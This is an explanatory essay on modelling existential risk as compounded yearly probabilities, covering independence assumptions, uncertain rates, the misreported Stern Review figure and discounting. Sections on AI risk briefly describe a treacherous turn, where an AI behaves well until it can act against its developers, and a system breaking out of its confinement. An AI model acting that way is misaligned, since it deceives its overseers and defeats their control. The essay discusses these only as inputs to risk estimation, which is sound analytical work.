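# Existential risk as a product of independent yearly risks, and what shared causes do to that model

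## Yearly risk, cumulative risk and the rule for combining them

Existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. A pandemic that killed one person in ten and left the rest to rebuild would not count, though many researchers would call it a global catastrophe. A review, *Extinction of the human species*, records one threshold for a global catastrophe of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another, from the Global Challenges Foundation, of 10% of the world's population. In *Existential Risks*, an early paper on the subject, Bostrom (2002) discussed nuclear holocaust alongside newer prospects such as nanotechnology and machine intelligence, and argued that fast technological progress may be bringing humankind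 to a critical phase.

Humanity has never suffered an existential catastrophe, so nobody can estimate the frequency from past cases the way an insurer does for house fires. A common substitute is to choose a small probability for a single year and compound it over the years ahead.

### The arithmetic

The yearly rate, which statisticians call the hazard, is the probability of catastrophe in a particular year, given that humanity has survived to the start of that year. Cumulative risk is the probability of at least one catastrophe by a stated date. A 10% risk by 2035 implies a much higher average yearly rate than a 10% risk by the year 3000.

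If a million copies of our world each face a constant 0.1% risk of catastrophe per year, 1,000 of them meet catastrophe in the first year and 999,000 survive. In the second year the risk applies only to the survivors, so 999 more are lost and 998,001 remain. Each further year multiplies the number of survivors by 0.999. After a century about 904,800 worlds remain and 95,200 have been lost, which is a cumulative risk of 9.5%.

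With p for the yearly rate and n for the number of years, the chance of getting through all n years is (1 − p)^n, and the cumulative risk is the remainder:

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

This is the constant-rate model. It gives every year the same known probability, independent of what happens in any other year.

| Yearly rate | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
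| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.18% | 1.8% | 17% | 84% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.99% |

Adding the yearly risks gives nearly the right cumulative risk when the total is small. A hundred years at 0.1% add up to 10%, and the correct figure is 9.5%. As the total grows, addition overstates the risk by more, because it counts each year's risk in full even though the catastrophe may already have happened. A hundred years at 1% add up to 100%, but the correct figure is 63%.

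At a constant yearly risk p, the average wait for a catastrophe is 1/p years, which is 100 years at 1% and 1,000 years at 0.1%. For any small p, the chance of a catastrophe within that time is about 63%, which is why that figure appears twice in the table. The chance reaches 50% sooner, after roughly 0.69/p years, which is 69 years at 1% and 693 years at 0.1%.

The formula can also be solved for the yearly rate. If the cumulative risk over n years is C, the equivalent constant yearly risk is 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n). In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. The chance of survival is then five in six, the hundredth root of 5/6 is about 0.9982, and the yearly risk is about 0.18%, or one in 550. Dividing one in six by a hundred gives 0.17%, which is close enough for most purposes.

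Figures converted this way can look comparable even when they describe different events. Vice's *The Looming Extinction of Humankind, Explained* cites a 2008 expert survey that put the risk of extinction this century at 19%, and the astronomer Martin Rees's view that civilisation has even odds of getting through the century. These convert to about 0.21% and 0.69% a year, but the first is the risk of extinction and the second is the risk that civilisation does not survive. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction*, a minister's lecture from May 2026, gives Ord's one in six as the odds of losing the whole species. Ord's category also includes unrecoverable collapse and other permanent losses, so on his view the odds of extinction alone are at most one in six and presumably lower.

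A risk figure for a whole century does not show whether the danger falls in the 2030s or the 2090s. Converting it to a yearly figure spreads the risk evenly because the formula assumes the same risk every year.

### What people use it for

Economists need a yearly rate mainly for discounting, not forecasting. When a government compares costs now with benefits later, it reduces the weight of the later benefits by a social discount rate, partly because nobody may be around to enjoy them. *A formula for success* (2020), a review of that rate by the consultancy Oxera, lists this "catastrophic risk", the probability that society will "fail to survive" a given year, among the risks that public projects face. At 0.1% a year, humanity has a 90.5% chance of surviving a century, so a benefit due in 100 years keeps 90.5% of its weight.

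The Australian Treasury lecture builds the same idea into a formula for social welfare. The formula multiplies the wellbeing of each future moment by a survival term, which equals 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. Nobody knows when the term will drop to 0, so the formula averages over the possibilities. If the yearly rate p is constant, the average value of the survival term after t years is (1 − p)^t, which is the compounding formula.

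Philosophers and effective altruists (people who try to work out where money and effort do the most good) use the calculation to value reductions in risk, and it matters a great deal whether they mean yearly or cumulative risk. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that it is a mistake to focus on cumulative risk when period risk, the risk within one limited stretch of time, is what matters. Suppose the risk is a constant 0.1% a year and some effort removes all of this year's risk. The cumulative risk for the century falls from 9.52% to 9.43%, and the chance of lasting 10,000 years stays below one in 20,000. Anyone who credits the effort with a large cut in humanity's total risk has assumed that it also protects later years, which needs a separate argument. Thorstad holds that correcting this mistake and two others pushes the value of reducing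 existential risk substantially below the leading estimates.

Forecasters of nuclear war also compound yearly rates. Journalists do too, which is how the best-known number in this area went wrong.

### How an assumption became an estimate

The assumption of a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction comes from the Stern Review, the study of the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government in 2006. Stern thought it wrong to give people's welfare less weight merely because they will be born later, but he made this assumption because a meteorite or a nuclear war might prevent them from being born. It also keeps the total benefit of a lasting improvement finite, which it would not be if every future year counted fully. With yearly weights of 1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on, the endless future adds up to the equivalent of 1,000 years.

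A round number is enough for that purpose. It would be an extreme forecast, though, because it implies that humanity has less than a one in 20,000 chance of surviving another 10,000 years, about as long as people have farmed.

Ten years later, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, written by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) for the Global Challenges Foundation, presented the number as something close to a forecast. According to *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), by the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman, the body of the report described the Stern Review as "suggesting" a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. Sandman calls this wording technically accurate and surely misleading. He reports that a full-page pull-quote then referred to "this estimate" and said that, if it was correct, the typical person was more than five times as likely to be killed by an extinction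 event as in a car crash.

The comparison is arithmetically correct. Geier (2016), in *Don't Worry About Car Crashes* in *Fortune*, gives an American's yearly chance of dying in a crash as 1 in 9,395, and 0.1% is more than nine times that. (The article also gives a lifetime risk of 1 in 120 as 1.2%, but it is 0.8%.) The 9.5% repeated in the coverage is also correct, since it is 0.1% a year compounded over a century.

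The attribution got worse as the figure was repeated. Geier wrote that the Stern Review "believe" there is a 0.1% chance. *Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely*, HughPickens.com's summary of the *Atlantic* story for the technology site Slashdot, attributed the 0.1% to the Foundation, as its estimate of the extinction risk from climate change or accidental nuclear war. *The end is nigh!* (Cook, 2016) attributed the rate to "scientists" and gave it as 0.1%, or perhaps as much as 0.2%. The later Vice article correctly described the Review as "stipulating" the figure, but still told readers that an existential catastrophe was likelier to kill them than a car accident.

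By then, a critic on Tumblr had checked the Review and pointed out that Stern never offered 0.1% as an empirical estimate. According to Sandman, the Global Priorities Project, the Oxford group behind the report, conceded the point in an errata post that linked to the critique, and asked *The Atlantic* for a correction. The magazine changed its text and added a note saying that it had presented "an economic modeling assumption" as "a vetted scholarly estimate". The note gave the assumption as a ".01 chance" of extinction per year, which Sandman noticed is ten times too high. A .01 chance per year compounds to 63% over a century.

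The statistician Salil Mehta was harsher, accusing the report of "egregious probability blunders" in *Atrocious Math Mars Atlantic "Mass Extinction" Article* (2016). The report compounded the risk correctly: 0.1% a year, held constant for a hundred years, does give 9.5%. But nobody had measured the 0.1%, and a century figure with a decimal place looks more like a finding than the assumption it came from. Sandman thought the report's main point survived, since people take precautions against car crashes despite the low odds and could do the same for catastrophes. That seems right as an argument for some precaution, which doesn't depend on the 9.5% figure, but any claim about how extinction compares with car crashes does depend on it.

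### The dispute

In the constant-rate model, any yearly rate p above zero makes catastrophe nearly certain over a long enough period, because (1 − p)^n approaches zero as n grows. A rate of one in a million a year gives a 50% chance of catastrophe after about 693,000 years and over 99.99% after ten million. People who hope for a very long future conclude that the yearly rate has to fall, and then keep falling or stay extremely low. They call this condition existential security, meaning that existential risk is low and stays low.

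That idea prompted a short exchange in the comments under "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case", a 2022 essay by the AI researcher Katja Grace ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Grace listed gaps in the usual argument that advanced AI could destroy humanity's future, and sketched how the world might look if each gap mattered. She thought this outcome was reasonable to worry about but did not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

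One commenter suggested asking whether the world in each of her sketches is existentially secure and, if it is not, listing what still stands in the way. The list might be long enough to push a reader towards "overwhelmingly likely"; the commenter's own figure was 80%. Another reader agreed with the direction, and thought that asking only how humanity might avoid catastrophe biases people towards lower estimates than asking how it might reach lasting safety.

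Another commenter objected to the first, mainly because the talk of security seemed to imply that only avoiding risk matters. The first commenter explained that existential risk means the chance of losing a large part of the future's value, which includes missing out on a very good future, and the objector accepted this point.

The definition does not answer the objector's two other points. The first, described as more minor, was a disagreement with the model the objector saw behind the idea of existential security, in which cumulative risk is "the product of small independent risk per year". (Strictly, the product is the chance of survival, and the factors are the yearly chances of surviving.) The second was that the objector doubted anyone should estimate risk from such a list of obstacles, because the obstacles are correlated, or mostly depend on a few more fundamental issues, such as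 takeoff speed and how tractable alignment is compared with capabilities.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI moves from automating AI research to far exceeding the best human experts. Alignment tractability is how much a given amount of safety research protects against AI systems pursuing goals that nobody intended. The objector's version compared how much effort achieves when spent on making AI safe with how much the same effort achieves when spent on making it powerful.

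How hard alignment turns out to be affects many of the obstacles on the list at once, along with the risk in every year in which people build advanced AI. Someone who multiplies a hundred yearly survival chances, or ten chances of clearing an obstacle, assumes that the factors are independent. The objection about years and the one about obstacles are therefore both objections to this assumption.

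## What the constant-rate model assumes

Multiplying yearly survival chances gives the correct result however closely the years are linked, as long as each year's rate is the probability of catastrophe given that humanity has survived up to that year. But someone who estimates a single rate today and uses it for every later year assumes that the years are independent.

### Why the product is always right

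The risk to the million copies of our world could instead vary from year to year. If 2% meet catastrophe in the first year, 980,000 remain. If 5% of those do in the second year, 931,000 remain, and if 1% of those do in the third, 921,690 remain. The share that survives all three years is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99, or 92.2%.

Each factor is the number of worlds at the end of a year divided by the number at its start. In the product the intermediate numbers cancel, leaving the final count over the original million. The cause of the losses makes no difference. Something in the first year may have made the second more dangerous, or one hidden fact may have settled the outcome of all three, and the fractions still cancel. This is the chain rule of probability. With h₁ for the rate in year 1, h₂ for the rate in year 2 given survival of year 1, and so on:

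survival over n years = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

The rule also works for shorter intervals. The economist Li Gan (2026) uses a monthly hazard in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, which models how regulators might pace AI development. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), about 11%. Gan's hazard changes with the capability of the AI models and the stock of safety knowledge, but the monthly values can still be added because each is conditional on no catastrophe so far.

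The constant-rate model is the special case in which every h equals p. Forecasters who use it normally assume that the rate stays the same from year to year, that one year's outcome carries no information about the next, and that they know the rate. Each assumption can fail while the other two hold or nearly hold.

### A rate that stays the same

When the rate rises, the constant-rate model gives too low an answer. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) works through a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to dominating top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control of it along the way. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not offer it as an estimate. Three quarters of the total hazard falls in the second half of the capability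 gains, so the first half carries a 29% chance of catastrophe. A forecaster who measured the hazard over the first half and assumed the same for the second would therefore get a total risk of 50% instead of 75%.

When the yearly risk falls over time, the constant-rate model overstates the total risk. Over an endless future it predicts certain loss, even though the risk may fall fast enough to leave a chance of lasting forever. *Survival Strategies* (2008) considers data on a hard drive that has a 50% chance of lasting a year. Suppose the owner adds another drive every year, in an independent location, and replaces any that fail. The chance of losing every copy is 50% in the first year, 25% in the second and 12.5% in the third. At a constant 50% yearly risk, the data would have about a 0.1% chance of lasting ten years. With the extra copies, it has a 29% chance of lasting forever, the same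 as its chance of lasting 1.79 years at the constant rate.

The chance of surviving forever is above zero only if the yearly rates fall fast enough that their sum stays finite. Yearly rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on fall too slowly. The chance of surviving n years is then 1/(n + 1), which shrinks towards zero.

The yearly risk can also rise and then fall, in which case a constant rate is too low for some years and too high for others. Clancy shows this in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), using pandemic forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which surveyed specialists and experienced generalist forecasters about long-run dangers. The median specialist put the chance of a genetically engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity at 1.22% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100. To find the risk between 2030 and 2050, Clancy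 divides the chance of no such pandemic by 2050 by the chance of none by 2030, then takes the twentieth root to get a yearly figure.

| Period | Implied yearly rate | Forecast by the end of the period | Result of freezing the first rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2030 | 0.18% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 2030–2050 | 0.35% | 8% | about 5% |
| 2050–2100 | 0.05% | 10.25% | about 13% |

The drop after 2050 depends partly on which futures the rate covers. Some of the forecasters' futures contain no pandemic because humanity has already gone extinct for other reasons or because AI has transformed society. Based on the specialists' views, Clancy puts the combined chance of those outcomes by 2100 at about 30%, and assumes that pandemics cannot happen in either. Excluding these futures raises the forecast for 2100 from 10.25% to 14.62%, and the implied yearly rate after 2050 from 0.05% to about 0.13%. The higher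 rate is the relevant one for estimating the risk to a world still much like ours.

### No information from one year to the next

Suppose that every winter for a hundred years, the load is too much for exactly ten of a thousand bridges. Anyone looking at a single winter would put the chance of collapse at 1%. The number of bridges that fall over the century depends on how often the same bridges are among the ten.

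Suppose that each winter for a century, ten of a thousand bridges are too weak to stand. If the ten are picked at random each winter, and can include bridges that have already fallen, about 63% of the bridges fall by the end of the century, as the constant-rate model predicts. If the same ten are too weak every winter, they fall in the first winter and the other 990 survive, so only 1% fall. If a different ten are too weak each winter, with no bridge picked twice, all thousand fall.

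The chain rule holds in all these cases, but the rates differ. If the same ten bridges are weak every winter, the rate is 1% in the first winter and zero afterwards, so a bridge still standing in spring is not one of the weak ten. If a different ten fall each winter, the risk to the surviving bridges rises from 10 in 1,000 in the first winter to 10 in 990 in the second, and by the last winter the ten that remain are certain to fall.

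Over a short period, when the summed risk is small, a forecaster who assumes independence may overestimate the total risk by a lot but can only underestimate it slightly. Ten winters with a 1% risk each have a total risk of 9.6% if they are independent. If they are linked, the total can be as low as 1% but no higher than 10%, the sum of the separate risks.

Structural engineers routinely deal with dependence between risks at different times. The *JCSS 2024 Tutorial*, teaching material from the Technical University of Munich, describes how to split a structure's life into intervals and calculate the chance of failure in each. When combining these chances, the engineer must account for dependence between failures in different intervals, because some quantities in the calculation do not vary with time and so affect every interval.

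Most of the shared causes people worry about in existential risk are weaknesses that persist from year to year. A dangerous flaw in nuclear command systems, for example, would add to the risk every year until somebody fixed it. Surviving one crisis could also make the next more dangerous, though this seems rarer. A civilisation might get through each crisis by drawing on a reserve that it cannot refill.

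### A rate the forecaster knows

Even if the yearly rate never changes and chance alone decides each year's outcome, the forecaster may not know the rate. Suppose it is equally likely to be zero or 0.2%. Over a thousand years, these rates give a 0% and an 86% chance of catastrophe, which average 43%. The chance of catastrophe next year is the average of the two rates, 0.1%, and compounding that over a thousand years gives 63%. Averaging the results for each possible rate never gives a higher answer than compounding the average rate, as the next section explains.

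People often compound a calculated probability instead of an average, and then the error can go the other way. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is giving its probability assuming the argument is sound. The theory, the model or the arithmetic may be wrong. When the chance of such a flaw is much larger than the calculated risk, they regard the estimate as suspect.

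For example, suppose a calculation estimates the risk from a danger at one in a million per year, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation is wrong and the true rate is one in a thousand. Over a thousand years, the calculated rate gives a risk of about 0.1%. Allowing for the possible mistake raises this about sevenfold, to 0.7%, nearly all of it from the case in which the calculation is wrong. Compounding the average yearly rate instead gives 1.1%, which is too high.

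For AI the possible range is much wider. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that there is little empirical evidence for assessing AI catastrophe, so experts often give their best guesses. Anyone who compounds such a guess over decades is treating it as a measured failure rate. Lohn recommends adding tools that do not require a probability.

### Krueger's retraction

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, has written about making this mistake himself. He had claimed that if running an AI system for one month has a 5% chance of destroying the world, running it for five years has about a 95% chance, since 1 − 0.95^60 is 0.954. He had made a similar claim about running many copies at once. He was later surprised that he could not recall anyone challenging him on this reasoning.

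His correction used a distinction from engineering. Aleatory uncertainty is due to chance, such as how a fair coin will land, while epistemic uncertainty is due to ignorance, such as whether a coin is fair or lands heads 75% of the time. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not.

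Krueger pointed out that his 5% might express ignorance about whether the system was completely safe or would destroy the world if run for even a day. Someone who gives the second possibility a 5% chance can run the system for five years and incur a 5% risk in total, because anyone who survives the first day knows that the system is safe. The risk is 5% in the first month and zero in each of the remaining 59, so the monthly survival chances multiply to 95%.

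He thought the absence of visible danger, such as a quiet first month, was some evidence that a real AI system was safe, but not strong evidence. An advanced system might behave well until it was strong enough to act against its developers, a possibility known as a treacherous turn.

Even a small recurring danger brings back most of the original alarm. Suppose the 5% risk in the first month consists of a 4% chance that the system destroys the world at once and, if it doesn't, a constant monthly risk of about 1%. The five-year risk is then 49%. If the 5% is split evenly between the two kinds of danger, the five-year risk is about 80%. Krueger still put a lot of weight on the risk staying roughly constant for as long as a system runs, because it might break out of its confinement or have a critical insight about the world at any moment.

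### Independence, not the kind of uncertainty

Krueger said that compounding works only when the 5% is purely a matter of chance. The people who replied found counterexamples in both directions.

In one thought experiment, an AI's values are settled when it is first switched on, with a 95% probability that it is aligned and a 5% probability that it is unaligned. The risk is still 5% after a decade, and running more copies of the same system does not change it. Even if the AI's values are settled by chance, the risk does not compound, because they are settled only once. Krueger agreed that chance was not sufficient for compounding but still thought it necessary.

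Another commenter replied that it was not necessary either. The calculation is valid if failure in one month is independent of failure in every other month, whatever the source of the uncertainty. The commenter's example was an AI system with perfectly good aims that still fails on a few questions, which researchers call adversarial examples. Suppose these make up 1% of all the questions a user could ask. Which questions they are is fixed, not random, but the user doesn't know which ones they are, so two different questions have roughly independent chances of being bad. After 100 questions, the chance of having hit at least one is 63%. Krueger accepted this too.

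| | Settled once | A fresh case each time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Random events in training fix the system's values: 5% stays 5% | Unpredictable faults strike each month: 5% a month becomes 95% in five years |
| Ignorance | Nobody knows which kind of system it is: 5% stays 5% | Nobody knows which questions are bad: 1% a question becomes 63% in 100 |

The commenter seems right, and the example shows how easily independence can fail. A user who asks the same question a hundred times faces a 1% risk, not the 63% that independence would imply. If bad questions cluster by subject, a user who stays on one subject faces a risk somewhere in between. If the user isn't sure whether the share of bad questions is 1% or 0.01%, that doubt applies to every question at once and does not compound.

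Another commenter, who maintained computer systems for a living, described a case between a single toss and a constant rate. New hardware and new code tend to fail soon after they start running. If AI systems behaved the same way, nearly all of the 5% risk would come at the beginning.

The line between chance (aleatoric uncertainty) and ignorance (epistemic uncertainty) is blurry. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, an ICLR blog post, compares the two categories to clouds that lose their edges as one gets closer. Bickford Smith and colleagues, in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), find existing discussions incoherent and suggest that two categories are too few for all the quantities researchers care about. The two kinds also often occur together. Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, give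 the example of wind on a building. Gusts are random, but engineers estimate their long-term pattern from historical records, so the description of the randomness is uncertain too.

The distinction still helps in practice because it prompts a forecaster to look for facts that stay fixed. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* describes a method for assessing earthquake hazards that keeps the two kinds of uncertainty separate throughout and shows users the full range due to ignorance. If two experts disagree about how often a fault slips, one of them is wrong in every year of the forecast. Ignorance about existential risk is often like this, which is why Krueger's correction works well for his own example. But a forecaster still has to check whether the unknown changes from year to year.

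The commenter who raised independence also thought that people should estimate the chance of an AI system ever becoming dangerous, given how long it will run, rather than the chance per second, because human intuition seemed likely to be much better for the overall figure. Krueger still thought the risk per unit of time was worth considering. Many AI systems might become dangerous eventually but not on any timescale that matters, and operators might want to run a potentially dangerous system for a limited period. If most of the risk lies far ahead, people can also hope to prepare in the meantime. These are good reasons to ask when the risk arises, which a single total cannot show, but they don't require the risk to be constant over time.

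### Frozen and rolling estimates

A frozen estimate is today's estimate reused for every future year. A forecaster revises a rolling estimate at the start of each year using all the available evidence, including the fact that humanity is still here. Both may start with the same number.

If four of the five percentage points are the risk of immediate destruction, both estimates are 5% for the first month. The frozen estimate stays at 5% a month, which compounds to a 95% risk over five years. The rolling estimate drops to about 1% once the first month has passed without disaster, because the forecaster can now rule out the worst kind of system. Multiplying the rolling estimate's monthly survival chances gives a 51% chance of surviving five years, so the correct five-year risk is 49%.

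A forecaster can write down that sequence in advance because the only new evidence will be that humanity has survived. Usually there will be other evidence too, such as safety tests, near misses and new weapons, so nobody can know today what next decade's estimate will be. For each future year, the chain rule then requires the average of the estimates forecasters would hold in that year, taken over all the ways humanity might have survived until then. A schedule of different rates for different periods, like the one Clancy derived from the pandemic forecasts, can supply these averages if each rate is conditional on humanity surviving to the start of its period.

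According to Gan, the AI Futures Project suggests capping the existential risk that each frontier AI company may impose, for example at 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. If the assessors reconsider all the evidence every month and put a company at exactly 1% each time, their estimates imply a risk of about 11% over the year. But suppose the 1% reflects doubt about whether one safety method works, and the company keeps running the same system. If a failure of the method would have shown up in the first month, assessors who estimate 1% again in the second are counting the same doubt twice.

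An estimate can therefore be revised often and still be frozen rather than rolling. A finance ministry could, for example, review its yearly catastrophe rate every five years and each time apply the new figure to all future years.

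## When the yearly rate is uncertain

A forecaster who isn't sure of the yearly rate should calculate the chance of survival for each possible rate, then average those chances. Statisticians call the result a mixture.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the world is sturdy, with no risk, and a 10% chance that it is fragile, with a risk of 10% a year. A sturdy world is certain to survive a century, while a fragile one has a 0.9^100 chance of surviving, or about 1 in 38,000. Weighting each world by its probability gives about a 90% chance of survival, so the cumulative risk is about 10%. The risk in the first year is 10% of 10%, or 1%. Compounding that 1% over the century would overstate the cumulative risk, putting it at 63%.

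With w₁ for the probability that the yearly rate is p₁, w₂ for the probability that it is p₂, and so on:

survival over n years = w₁ × (1 − p₁)^n + w₂ × (1 − p₂)^n + …

### Why doubt about a fixed rate lowers the total

The mixture never gives a higher cumulative risk than the average rate compounded. This follows from Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of curved functions. With E for the average over the possible rates, it reads:

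E[(1 − p)^n] ≥ (1 − E[p])^n

The proof is short. On a graph of the chance of surviving n years against the yearly rate p, the curve (1 − p)^n drops steeply at first and then flattens out, because a world with a high rate has little chance of survival left to lose. A curve of this shape never dips below any of its tangents. Let m be the average rate, and draw the tangent at m. Then for every possible rate p:

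(1 − p)^n ≥ (1 − m)^n − n(1 − m)^(n−1) × (p − m)

Averaging both sides over the possible rates gives the inequality, because the average of p − m is zero and the last term disappears. The two sides are equal only if n is 1 or the forecaster knows the rate exactly.

Over two years, the true chance of survival exceeds the chance calculated by compounding the average rate by exactly the variance of the rate (the average squared distance from the mean). In the fragile-or-sturdy world, the variance is 0.0009, so the true chance is 98.10% rather than 98.01%. After a century, the gap is 53 percentage points.

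Uncertainty over a narrow range matters much less. If the rate could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, with every value equally likely, the mixture gives a century risk of 62%, compared with 63% from compounding the 1% average. In general, compounding the average is nearly right when the rate multiplied by the number of years is small for every rate the forecaster considers plausible. A small average is not enough, because a slight chance of a very high rate can account for most of it.

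### Three models with the same first year

A third model lies between a known rate and a choice of two worlds. It spreads the forecaster's belief over every rate from 0 to 1 with a Beta distribution, a type of curve statisticians use for unknown probabilities. Beta(1, 99), for example, gives each rate p a density of 99(1 − p)^98. The average rate is then 1%, with about a 9% chance that the rate is below 0.1% and about a 0.6% chance that it is above 5%.

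To find the chance of surviving n years, multiply the density by (1 − p)^n and add up over all the rates:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n × 99(1 − p)^98 dp = 99/(99 + n)

| Model | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate of 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 9.2% | 50% | 91% |
| 10% chance of a 10% rate, otherwise zero | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |

All three forecasters would give the same risk for next year, but their estimates for the century range from 10% to 63%. A yearly figure alone is therefore a poor guide to the risk over a century. The forecaster also has to state how confident they are in the figure and what the rate might be if it's wrong.

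The models also differ in that a year without a catastrophe lowers the estimated risk in the Beta model but not for a forecaster who is certain the rate is 1%. In the Beta model, the chance of surviving t + 1 years divided by the chance of surviving t years is (99 + t)/(100 + t), so after t years without a catastrophe, the risk in the next year is 1/(100 + t).

| Quiet years so far | Constant rate | Beta(1, 99) | Fragile or sturdy |
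|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.91% | 0.37% |
| 50 | 1% | 0.67% | 0.006% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.50% | 0.00003% |

The forecaster who is unsure whether the world is fragile or sturdy learns fastest, because a fragile world would probably have ended within a decade or so. The rates fall even though no possible world has become safer. By the chain rule, multiplying the yearly survival chances down any column still gives the right total.

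### Falling rates without any improvement

Engineers have seen the same thing in machines. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) describes the statistician Frank Proschan's analysis of air-conditioning failures on 17 Boeing 720 airliners. He found no significant trend in the failures of any single plane, and concluded that each had a constant failure rate, though the rates might differ between planes. When he pooled the intervals between failures from all 17, the failure rate seemed to fall with time since the last failure. A test of whether every plane shared one constant rate gave a p-value of 0.007, which means that data at least this extreme would be very unlikely if they did.

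Hard drives behave similarly. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) explains why a mixed fleet can appear to have "infant mortality", a burst of early failures, when no individual drive does. If drive models have different constant failure rates, the weaker models fail first and the survivors are mostly the better ones. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) shows formally that the overall rate for a mixture of two constant rates falls steadily towards the lower one.

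Someone with a fleet of planes or drives can check which explanation is right by following each plane or drive separately, but humanity has only one history. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* points out that nobody can really tell from a single history whether the system had a hidden trait all along or whether past events changed its rate. A long quiet period could mean that the world was always sturdy or that people learned to manage the danger.

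The Lindy effect is the tendency of some things to have longer futures the longer they have already lasted. For example, a book in print for three hundred years will probably outlast one in print for three. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that the effect also appears when the true rate never changes, as long as nobody knows what the rate is. The effect is therefore not proof that such things grow more robust with age, though people often take it as a sign that they do.

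Suppose the rate is equally likely to be anything between zero and some maximum K. As t grows, the chance of surviving t years approaches 1/(Kt), and the estimated yearly rate after surviving them approaches 1/t. Something that has lasted t years then has about an even chance of lasting t more. Laplace reached a similar formula in the early 19th century by imagining draws from an urn with an unknown mix of black and white balls. After n white balls in a row, the chance that the next ball is black is 1/(n + 2). Someone who reasoned as Laplace did would arrive at the Beta(1, 99) model after 98 quiet years.

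Ord calls the gain in robustness evidential, not causal, because the observer has learned something about the object without the object changing. The estimated yearly rate can fall even if the object is getting weaker. If the true rate grows in proportion to time, and only the speed of growth is unknown, the estimate after t quiet years still falls roughly as 2/t. The effect disappears when the true rate grows exponentially, which may be why it doesn't apply to human lifespans.

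He also warns against relying on the average lifetime in such models. If the yearly rate follows a Beta(1, 99) distribution instead of being a constant 1%, the chance of catastrophe reaches 50% after 99 years instead of 69, but the average wait rises from 100 years to infinity. This happens because the distribution gives some weight to very low rates, which imply enormous lifetimes. No evidence bears on those lifetimes, and a danger that the model leaves out could cut them short. An argument that rests on humanity's expected lifespan has the same weakness.

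(In February 2026 Ord also dropped a constant-rate assumption of his own. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts evidence that AI agents become less likely to fail at any given moment the further they get into a long task.)

### The same argument about interest rates

Economists arrived at the same mathematics by studying the discount rates that governments apply to future benefits. A constant rate reduces the present value of a benefit several centuries away to almost nothing. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) asked what happens if nobody knows what the right rate will be.

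A benefit will be worth $1 million in 200 years, and the right discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. At 1% a year, compounded continuously, the benefit is worth about $135,000 today, and at 5% it is worth $45. The average is about $68,000. Discounting at the average rate of 3% gives $2,500, which is too low by a factor of about 27. Weitzman argued that economists should average the discount factors (the fractions of value left after 200 years), not the rates. Nearly all of the average comes from the 1% case, because the 5% rate shrinks the benefit to almost nothing. Over a long enough period, the effective rate falls to the lowest rate considered possible.

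Ord notes that the same mathematics applies to an uncertain rate of catastrophe. The discount factor becomes the chance of survival, and the lowest possible discount rate becomes the lowest possible yearly risk. Weitzman also showed that if each possible rate is constant over time, the effective rate falls at a speed equal to the variance of the rates, with each scenario weighted by its remaining value. For catastrophes, the weights are the probabilities of each possible world given that humanity has survived so far. The first year without a catastrophe therefore lowers the estimated yearly risk by about 0.09 percentage points in the fragile-or-sturdy model but only 0.01 points in the Beta model, which has a much smaller variance.

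The argument has affected discounting in practice. Freeman, Groom and Pizer trace declining discount rates to Weitzman, say that the UK and France have adopted them, and ask whether the US should too.

This result depends on the unknown rate being persistent. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) argues for lower long-run discount rates when the rate is uncertain and "highly correlated over time", and estimates the size of the effect from two centuries of American interest rates. Weitzman accepted a similar limit. If rates drift back to a long-run average very slowly, his result holds for distant centuries but fails for the millennia beyond them.

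In the fragile-or-sturdy world, the risk over a century depends heavily on how long each condition lasts. If the condition never changes, the risk is 10%. If it is reset at random every ten years, with a 10% chance of being fragile each time, the risk is 49%. If it is reset every year, the risk is 63%, the same as for a constant yearly risk of 1%, because a year without catastrophe then provides no evidence about the next year's risk.

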